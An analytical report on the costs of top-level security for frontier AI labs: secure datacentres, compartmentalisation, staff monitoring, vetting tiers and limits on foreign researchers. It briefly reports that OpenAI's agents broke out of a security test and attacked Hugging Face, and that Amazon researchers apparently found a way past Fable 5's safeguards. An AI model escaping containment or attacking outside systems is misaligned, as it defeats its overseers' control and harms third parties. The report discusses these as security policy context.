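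Before anyone uses a government SCIF for secret work, an official has to accredit it, certifying that it meets the rules. The US Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), says this must happen before or at handover so that it doesn't disrupt the work the building is for. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the wait for a government official by letting the company's own security chief accredit the building. They are unsure how much assurance this provides compared with government accreditation. If it provides too little, companies will depend on a government office that may have few people to spare.

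Delay is expensive because a finished datacentre earns nothing while idle. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American datacentre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. The estimate comes from a study of permits and grid connections, but a datacentre awaiting accreditation is just as idle. A one-year wait for accreditation could cost as much as the secure construction at Abilene in the table, at 2012 prices.

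Moving into existing government buildings would not necessarily be faster. The Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (2025) describes a site that needs new buildings for a classified datacentre because the existing ones lack the electricity, cooling and space for expected growth. Building on government land is more promising. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Department of Energy sites, two private datacentres and three retired plants, and found moderate potential at most of them. Two of the three best were government sites with long experience of guarding secrets: Pantex, the nuclear weapons plant in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus. A company building at either might have less work to do on fences and guards, but would still need a new building and the right chips.

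A less ambitious facility, one that only runs finished models, could be ready sooner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies or governments could build SL5 datacentres of this kind now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. It keeps features to a minimum so that engineers can prove mathematically that the critical parts behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such sites mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Nobody has yet shown that the design works at scale, and it would not help a company that needs to train its next model in secret.

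Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top security levels to plan now for slow items such as buildings, staff vetting programmes and supply-chain checks, even if full use is years away. They think some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

### The cost of not selling the best model

Customers can't reach a model behind an air gap, and a copy on a connected network would give spies an easier target. A company at SL5 would therefore have to sell a weaker model or wait until the best one no longer needed so much protection.

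The loss depends on how many customers would leave for a rival. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year and a quarter of that depends on having a model as good as anyone else's. Keeping the best model inside could then cost up to $15 billion a year, several times the whole construction premium in the earlier example. The loss would be much smaller if most customers were satisfied with the second-best model, or if every leading company had to follow the same rules. Some sales could also continue from inside secure buildings. Nevo expects his pilot sites to run sensitive work for government clients, but that market is much smaller than the commercial one.

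The problem will shrink if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the best models become worth more for a company's own research than for sale. A company might then keep its best model to itself and switch the chips that now serve customers to research. But a company that relies on sales to finance its next datacentre may find it hard to give them up, even if it expects research to be worth more eventually. The argument is strongest for companies with other large sources of income, and weakest if SL5 becomes necessary before research is mostly automated.

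### What tighter security has cost so far

No AI company has built a full SL5 facility, but some have recently accepted delays for tighter controls. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, then its unreleased flagship model, that did not meet new security requirements. It also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

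Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each costs the company $1 million a year, that is $150 million a year in pay, and the products they would have worked on will arrive later or not at all. Anthropic also wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The cost of pauses is harder to estimate. A cluster that costs $5 billion a year to own and run costs about $190 million for two weeks, but a company can usually use the chips for other work during a pause. The main loss is the delay to the paused project, and the size of that loss depends on what competitors do in the meantime.

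These measures also served to contain the companies' own models. OpenAI's August pauses came after its AI agents broke out of a security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the same controls would hinder a foreign spy, but the companies have not said how much of the work they would have done just to stop spies. The pauses and transfers therefore don't measure the cost of that protection, and they include none of the secure buildings or new chips that SL5 would require.

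## What do compartments and surveillance do to the work and the staff?

Besides paying for buildings and chips, a company would have to change how its staff work and, at the highest security levels, how they live. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, has the fullest public list of these changes. Staff carry insights in their heads, so protecting insights restricts daily life more than protecting model weights does.

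### How the rules tighten

The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL5 also follows every rule from the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require without recommending that any company adopt it.

| Level | Compartments | Checks on staff | Limits on work and private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, set exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Staff may not send sensitive insights over insecure channels |
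| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, member lists and separate non-disclosure agreements | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | No personal devices for AI research, clear desks in sensitive areas |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Insider-risk surveillance, reports on relationships, compulsory holidays and job rotation | Travel limits, remote work only from approved places, screening on the way out, review of publications |
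| ISL5 | Nobody in two top compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent check for certain insights | No remote work on insights, further travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

The software at ISL3 compares what people do on the company's systems with what they normally do. Opening hundreds of files from another team's project might raise an alarm, but so would many innocent habits. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are spies, and in one month the software has a 50 per cent chance of flagging each spy and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each other employee. On average, it would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people. Security staff would have to investigate all of them, and if the systems were air-gapped, any researcher whose access they suspended during the investigation could do very little work.

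Some of the rules that sound most oppressive take little time. Ten minutes of exit screening a day would use about 2 per cent of an eight-hour day. Other rules interfere with the research itself. At ISL4, a company may plant false information to find out who leaks it, and a researcher who takes a planted result seriously could waste a week on it.

The ban on belonging to two top compartments would probably disrupt research most. Suppose one compartment has a new model architecture and another has a new reinforcement learning method. Somebody would need to understand both to find out whether they work together. The company could merge the compartments, or one team could give the other a finished component without explaining it, though that would make problems harder to diagnose. A research director dividing chips between the two teams would know the details of only one project. Brass-Gershovich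 and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Existing secure sites seem less strict. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes sites where a few people have access to several working areas, although staff can't take even a fitness tracker into some zones.

Dividing 300 researchers into ten sealed compartments of 30 would cut the number of pairs who can discuss their work freely by about 90 per cent, from 44,850 to 4,350. The real loss would be smaller, since most of those pairs would never have talked and a sensible company would keep close collaborators together. But a company can't easily plan for useful conversations that nobody expected.

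In return, a single spy in this example learns a tenth of the secrets instead of all of them. Having several spies quickly weakens this protection. Five placed at random would reach about four of the ten compartments on average, and a competent intelligence service would choose their positions deliberately.

OpenAI has already introduced some of these measures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had been tightening its security, and had moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI divided sensitive projects into what staff called "tents". During development of its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the project in a shared office. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and blocked internet connections unless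 they were approved.

On RAND's scale, the tents resemble the compartments of ISL3, and biometric locks appear at ISL4. One person told the newspaper that access was all or nothing at first, and that OpenAI later let people into the particular projects they needed. That suggests the first version was too crude and the company could adjust it. OpenAI kept releasing new models under these rules, so the rules didn't stop its research, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they slowed it.

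### What the experts disagreed about

Very few of the experts behind RAND's levels were AI researchers. Twenty people took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by filling in worksheets on their own. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Its list of participants by expertise includes four people in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in how spies recruit or manipulate people, one in AI research and one in AI safety.

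This panel is a reasonable one for judging how a spy would get in, but the team didn't ask it to measure how much a compartment slows an experiment, and it is poorly suited to judging that. The participants rated how feasible each attack was and how well a company could counter it. The team compared the two ratings to see which levels were too weak or too strong.

The experts largely agreed that compartments and checks on staff were necessary for protecting insights, but they were sharply divided over measures that would badly hurt productivity, collaboration or the company's culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth that burden for a particular company. More expertise in espionage won't settle this, because the answer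 depends on how valuable the insights are and how much research the rules would prevent. The workshop produced no figure for either.

### Five tiers of vetting

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts a company's staff by how much damage they could do. Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the protected weights (SenL-5). A companion document defines the tiers in detail. The draft itself sets out the main obligations:

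| Tier | Vetting | Obligations and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Standard non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval |
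| SenL-5 | Interviews as at SenL-4; new screening every 13 months | Also accepts special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring on protected systems and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that Americans fill in for a security clearance. Everyone in the company would complete it, including people at the lowest tier.

A company can check court records and phone referees, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files to find out whether a referee works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they doubt that it is enough against the attackers they describe. The US government has since shown some interest in helping. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence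 agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the memorandum listed help with vetting staff. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide what should count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens, who face further obstacles.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company could carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

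### Who may sit at a desk alone?

The draft's escort rule could affect daily work more than the rest of its vetting scheme. Everyone outside the top tier, including visiting technicians and people in the second-highest tier, must have a top-tier escort, and the company must log everything the escorted person does. Two authorised people must also be present in a protected area at all times.

That is normal enough for a server room, but researchers' computers have to be in protected areas too, so the rule also covers their desks. The draft doesn't specify how many people one escort may watch. In an office of 300 researchers with 20 in the top tier, the other 280 would need 28 escorts at any moment if each escort can watch ten people, and 280 if each can watch only one.

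At $300,000 each, 28 escorts would cost $8.4 million a year, which is affordable. Security is a bigger concern, because hiring them would more than double the number of people who can enter protected areas unescorted and give spies 28 more people to approach. An escort who watches closely enough to notice a theft also sees the research on the screens, so escorts hired to protect the weights would add to the number of people who know the research insights.

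Compartments increase the number of top-tier staff needed. At five people per post, as with the guards, keeping two top-tier people in an area around the clock takes about ten. If the office has ten top compartments in separate areas, and nobody may belong to two of them, the company needs about 100. It could interpret the two-person rule as applying only while an area is in use, which would save most of the night shifts, but a researcher outside the top tier who wanted to work on a Sunday would still need two top-tier colleagues to come in.

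Another solution is to put all 300 researchers in the top tier. Nobody would then need an escort on an ordinary working day, and two people would still have to approve operations on the weights. But everyone would face the interviews, the intensive monitoring and the restrictions after leaving that Thiergart and colleagues designed for custodians of the weights. The company would also lose much of the benefit of sorting people into tiers.

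The authors probably had datacentres in mind when they wrote this rule, and will probably have to change it for offices. An obvious change would be to add a type of area where people from lower tiers can use the network without an escort because they have no physical access to the weights. No public revision appears to do this yet. Thiergart and colleagues left the rule in the overview when they updated the web copy of the draft in June 2026. Luis Cosio, one of the authors, was due to present an adaptation of the SCIF rules at a datacentre security workshop in July, according to the agenda from the US standards agency NIST (2026). The talk's title includes "secure work areas", so the task force may be working on separate rules for offices. MATS's call for fellows also lists the next version of the standard among the team's projects.

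### Compartments at Los Alamos

The best-known precedent for compartments in a large research project is the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, called compartments the heart of security in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that each person should know everything needed for his own job and nothing else. He also thought this kept scientists from spending time on other people's problems.

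Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted his scientists to understand the whole problem, so he held a weekly colloquium where they heard about work across the laboratory. Groves disliked this but tolerated it. The laboratory offset some of this openness by strictly isolating its staff from the outside world. Censors read their mail, and they couldn't tell their relatives where they lived or what they were doing.

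At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British mission, was probably the most damaging. He worked on the theory of implosion, the method behind the plutonium bomb, and gave the Soviets a detailed description of it in 1945. Their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

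Stricter compartments probably would not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed most of what he gave away for his own job. Better vetting might have, since he had been a communist in Germany and the Americans relied on the British to vouch for him. Compartments do seem to have limited what David Greenglass could pass on. He was an army machinist who knew much less than Fuchs, and his sketches were fairly crude. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Dayton in Ohio, where Groves's rules were stricter. His job measuring radiation gave him a reason to visit many parts of the plants. An AI project would have people in similar positions, such as security staff, escorts and the engineers who keep the computers running.

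Richard Feynman's 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below* gives a rare account of how secrecy affected the speed of work. Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine in the next three months, nine times the rate. Feynman said they started working at night and invented better methods.

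Telling them the purpose of their work can't explain the whole difference. Feynman had also just taken over the group, and it found a way to run several problems through the machines at once. He was recalling events from 30 years earlier and liked a good story. Still, his account suggests that people who don't know the purpose of their work can't find better ways to achieve it, a loss we would miss if we counted only the conversations that secrecy prevented.

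Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence for either side. The laboratory succeeded quickly with open discussion inside a closed site, but it lost its most important secrets. We can't know whether fully enforcing Groves's rules would have delayed the bomb or limited what Fuchs learned. An AI company that copied Oppenheimer's arrangement would rely heavily on vetting everyone inside, and the draft SL5 standard expresses the least confidence about vetting.

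### What monitoring does to people

The evidence on monitoring is more systematic, though it comes from other kinds of work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples totalling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, and workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

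Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or breaking rules. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same underlying studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

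These effects are small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59 per cent of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. Monitoring is meant to prevent misconduct but is linked with more counterproductive behaviour. Some of that link may exist because employers have more reason to monitor a workforce that is already misbehaving.

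These numbers offer little evidence that monitoring would ruin a laboratory, but it is hard to say how far they apply to AI researchers. Many of the studies were of students in experiments or workers whose output is easy to count, such as call-centre staff. Those workers' employers wanted more output, whereas an AI company would be looking for spies. Staff might find that less insulting, especially if they believe the threat is real. But call-centre workers don't usually have to report relationships or travel plans to their employers, and the studies provide little evidence about rules that extend into private life.

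Research also depends on behaviour that security software is likely to flag. A good researcher reads code from projects she doesn't work on, downloads a lot of old results and stays late when an experiment gets interesting. If she learns that this leads to an interview with the security team, she may stop doing it. The company would lose ideas without seeing any change in her measurable output.

The finding about openness suggests an easy improvement, which is to tell staff which systems the company watches, what triggers an alarm and who sees the results. The company can't be open about everything, because a planted falsehood only works if staff don't know which document contains it. But most monitoring of file access would still work if staff knew about it.

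### Too few people to notice a mistake

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, raises a more serious objection to secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He argues that a company that hides its most advanced AI also hides it from most of the people who could find out that it is unsafe. The small group of experts left inside the company would be in a hurry, depend on the leadership for their jobs and access, and mostly hear from colleagues who shared their assumptions. Outside scientists could not correct them because they would not know what the company was doing.

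The argument depends on how people find such mistakes. Suppose each person who sees a plan has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. With 300 people, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone notices. With only the 30 in one compartment, the chance falls to 26 per cent. But if those 30 are specialists who each have a 10 per cent chance, it rises to 96 per cent, and the other 270 people would add little. Secrecy is most dangerous when the flaw lies outside the specialists' field, or when they all make the same mistake and their chances of noticing it are no longer independent.

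Feynman's lecture has an example of the first kind. Workers at Oak Ridge were handling uranium without knowing how much of it could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw that the way they stored it could become dangerous. Some officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but they didn't know that a much smaller amount can be dangerous in solution, because water slows neutrons down. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. Secrecy about the bomb's physics had kept the plant's staff from learning what they needed to run it safely, and Segrè found the error because he was allowed to look in from another compartment.

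Defenders of strict security can reply that staff bound by secrecy can still raise concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce whistleblower protection at ISL2, and their levels are cumulative, so it still applies at ISL5. Intelligence agencies keep much greater secrets than AI companies do, yet their staff can take certain serious concerns to an inspector general and from there to the intelligence committees of Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers.

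Kokotajlo has supported proposals of this kind. In 2024 he signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, but accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets. Later that year he and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that companies publish what their most advanced systems can do, what goals they train those systems to follow and why they believe the systems are safe. A company could do most of that without revealing its weights or methods. The argument for safety would be the hardest part, because outside experts may be unable to judge it without knowing how the company trained the model.

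The reply works well for someone who has seen a danger and is afraid to speak, but it doesn't help when nobody has seen the danger, which is Kokotajlo's main worry. A worker at Oak Ridge, for example, would have had nothing to report through even an excellent channel. A company would need people whose job is to look for safety problems across compartments. It could clear a small review team for all of them, but that would break the ISL5 rule against belonging to two top compartments and give spies a short list of very valuable targets. Using a separate reviewer for each compartment would follow the rule but might miss a danger that arises only when two projects are combined.

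Monitoring can also discourage staff from raising concerns through the channels they have. According to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. A researcher who keeps telling her managers that a model is unsafe may show both signs. If security staff can suspend her access because of them, she has good reason to keep quiet, even if the company has promised to protect whistleblowers. The company could reduce this risk by requiring someone outside the security team and her chain of command to approve any suspension of a person who has recently raised a safety concern. The approver would need clearance for her compartment to judge whether the concern was sound.

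## Which researchers would the rules shut out?

Some researchers would accept monitoring, compartments and travel limits and still be ineligible. The US government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens. Export law can also deny a foreign researcher access to a technology even when she works for an American company in San Francisco. A project that relied on either system would lose part of today's workforce. The size of that loss is hard to estimate because published figures group people by birthplace or university, but eligibility depends on citizenship and immigration status.

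### How many AI researchers are foreign?

The claim that most of America's best AI researchers come from abroad is usually based on *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It found that 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with ten and Taiwan with nine. CSET selected the researchers by measures such as publications and citations, so they may not resemble the staff of an AI company.

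The 70 per cent also combines two groups. It would presumably include an American with a doctorate from Oxford and someone born in Taiwan who has been a US citizen for 30 years. Neither is foreign under export law, and both are eligible for a clearance.

The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker sorts researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, by where they took their first degree. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, the share of top researchers at American institutions who had Chinese first degrees rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022, when 37 per cent had American ones. The sample was fairly small. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts it at 675 researchers for 2019, of whom 100 were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to origin, since someone who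 left China as a child and studied at Stanford counts as American-educated.

The tracker's worldwide figures are easy to confuse with these. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reports that 47 per cent of top researchers worldwide came from China in 2022, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Many of them work in China, so they don't affect who could staff an American project.

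Some newer figures are doubtful. According to Just Security's article on vetting foreign staff, which cites the tracker, 38 per cent of researchers at leading conferences in 2024 were educated in China, and 72 per cent of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions. The same numbers appear on a website presented as MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, version 3.0, but another page on that site is dated June 2020 yet discusses data from 2024. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports nearly the opposite, that almost 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025. The 2022 figures are safer, though they are now four years old.

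None of these sources gives the share of researchers who are not US citizens, and the companies don't publish it. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* says only that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and that many foreigners work on such models at the other frontier companies.

### How a clearance works

A researcher can get a security clearance only if an employer with government approval to handle classified information sponsors her for a job that requires access to it. An AI company's own methods are usually not classified, so the company can't use the clearance system just to check whether its staff are trustworthy.

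Once she has a sponsor, she fills in the SF-86, reporting where she has lived and worked, whom she knows abroad, what she owes and whether she has used drugs. Investigators check her answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her. An official then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, loyalty to another country and money problems. Having parents in Shanghai doesn't automatically disqualify an American citizen, but the official has to consider whether someone could use them to put pressure on her. If she passes, automated checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance. She needs a further approval to see the kind of intelligence material that people read in a SCIF.

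In early 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and it can take much longer for someone who has spent years abroad. The draft SL5 standard allows a company only six months to switch on its protections, so a company that wanted cleared staff on the first day of protection would have to start the clearance process well before it decided to switch.

People without US citizenship are ineligible, even permanent residents who have lived in the country for decades. The law also bars current users of illegal drugs. These have included cannabis under federal law, though California permits it, so the rule could affect some American researchers too.

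There is one narrow exception for non-citizens. An agency can give someone with rare expertise limited access for a particular project, up to the level of Secret. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of her life, and the agency can only show her information that the United States would be willing to release to her country. A British researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen who arrived three years ago almost certainly would not.

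### How a deemed-export licence works

Export law applies to particular technologies and is more lenient about who counts as foreign. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum have the same access as citizens. Everyone else is a "foreign person", and showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The company first has to find out whether she would see anything controlled. Published research is exempt, so anyone may read an AI paper, but the exemption doesn't cover a company's unpublished methods. A rule from January 2025 would have extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

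Next, the company works out which country's rules apply. The Commerce Department goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats someone born in Beijing who is now a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Under the State Department's separate rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), every citizenship a person has ever held counts.

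The Commerce Department lets companies share some technologies with nationals of partner countries without a licence. According to Just Security, Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The company must apply for a licence for each person separately and include her CV, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. They can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the company has to keep her away from the controlled work.

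The regulations give officials 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, but this excludes time spent waiting for more information, and a large backlog of export licence applications built up in 2025. Even if a decision takes only 90 days, a researcher hired to improve a model that takes three months to train could miss the whole training run.

The State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. This is awkward for AI companies because a model may produce controlled military information in response to a question, and nobody can be sure in advance whether it will. A model is most likely to do so in tests of whether it can help someone build a weapon. Just Security expects companies to exclude Chinese staff from some of those tests but let them keep using the models for other work.

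The same person can therefore be foreign under one system and not under the other:

| Researcher | Foreign person in export law? | Eligible for an ordinary clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, born in China | No | Yes, subject to checks on foreign ties |
| US citizen, born in Ohio, first degree from Beijing | No | Yes, subject to the same checks |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No | No |
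| Canadian citizen on a work visa | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | No |

All five could be among CSET's 70 per cent. Export law would treat two of them as foreign, and a project that required clearances would lose three. RAND's highest level for protecting insights calls for a government clearance "or an equivalent check". That alternative matters a great deal to the Indian and Canadian researchers, because a private check doesn't have to exclude non-citizens.

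### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied a nationality limit to frontier models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to a smaller group of organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, thought they had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it reveal flaws in software, and the government took their findings seriously.

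On 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explicitly included deemed exports, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed this that evening.

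Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign, so it turned off both models for all of them. The models were offline by 10 p.m., according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This was an unusual reason for shutting out every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq, found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. They also noted that the Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

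A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites a source who said more than 100 organisations had access. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence for the version with more safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

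The licence requirement covered the foreign staff for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. There appears to be no public count of the people affected, and no report of a particular project that stopped. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans* that many foreign nationals at the company would be unable to access the models. The Daily Herald's statement that the order could upend work inside Anthropic was a prediction made on the first evening. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* relays New York Times reporting that staff asked each other what the problem was and what to tell clients.

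A false rumour also spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, had lost access to the company's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeats this in its headline, but the article says he has a green card and the order didn't apply to him.

Suppose such an order applied to a company where a third of the researchers are foreign persons, spread at random over teams of six. About 91 per cent of the teams would include at least one foreign person. Those teams would have to organise their work around colleagues who couldn't use the model, and might also have to keep its outputs from them.

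A foreign researcher could lose access to more than the model itself. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that the restriction can also cover internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model. If an AI company used its best model to review code, search documents and summarise experiments, a foreign researcher working behind an air gap would have neither that model nor the online tools it was meant to replace.

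### Why the case says little about recruiting

The episode shows that foreign researchers at an American AI company can lose access to their main tool in one evening, through no fault of their own. They have some reason to expect this to happen again. A source told Gold that people in early discussions of the June executive order on AI had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, though the idea never reached a draft. Just Security notes that the settlement covered only these two models.

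It would be hard to tell from hiring figures whether the order put anyone off joining Anthropic. Suppose the company makes 20 job offers a month to foreign researchers and 80 per cent normally accept. In 18 days it would make 12 offers. If the order cut the acceptance rate to 70 per cent, the company would lose about one recruit, too few to distinguish from chance.

A longer period would provide more data, but more events could then explain any change in hiring. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and either might have influenced a candidate. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals would help less than usual, because a candidate worried about the government's attitude to foreigners would worry about working for them too. To learn much, researchers would need several companies' records of offers and acceptances by immigration status, from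 well before the order until well after it. No company appears to have published such records.

### The case for limits by nationality

Foreign researchers' nationality can matter even if they are loyal, because a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people. It can refuse to renew their passports, and it may be able to threaten their parents' jobs or freedom. A researcher who would refuse a bribe might give in to such a threat. Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

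Vetting is also least reliable for applicants from the countries where this danger is greatest. American investigators can't question an applicant's former neighbours in Beijing as they could in Ohio, and a hostile intelligence service could supply false records. A company that judges these applicants only by their conduct therefore has to rely on an account of their past that it can't check.

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took more than 500 documents, was a Chinese citizen with undisclosed ties to companies in China. A jury later convicted him of economic espionage.

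Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 200 are Chinese citizens. If one in 500 of them is a spy, compared with one in 5,000 of everyone else, the company has 0.76 spies on average. Excluding all 200 would reduce that to 0.36, roughly halving the risk, but the company would lose 200 people, nearly all of them innocent. These rates are invented, and the benefit depends heavily on them. If Chinese citizens were no more likely to spy than anyone else, excluding them would cut the risk by only a tenth.

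The benefit might also shrink over time. A foreign service that could no longer use its own citizens would try harder to recruit Americans. Soviet intelligence did this well at Los Alamos, where three of the four known spies were born in the United States. The fourth, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen, so a citizens-only rule would have stopped him. But it would also have kept out Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first nuclear reactor, and Emilio Segrè, who noticed the dangerous uranium at Oak Ridge. Both were still Italian citizens when the laboratory opened.

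American employers have limited freedom to introduce nationality rules themselves. They can refuse to sponsor work visas, but they ordinarily can't reject a US citizen because she was born in China. They have more freedom when a law or government contract requires citizenship, so a broad nationality limit would probably have to come from the government.

Strict rules are easiest to justify for a few jobs. If only 20 of the 2,000 employees can move the raw weights, a company could fill those posts under very strict rules, including a nationality limit if the law allowed it, and lose hardly any researchers. Insights are harder to protect this way because hundreds of people may need to know them to do their work. Applying the same limit to all of them would exclude a large part of the research staff.

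### Vetting by role and conduct

In other industries, firms that employ foreigners around controlled technology write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that AI companies adapt this model and check people more closely the more damage they could do.

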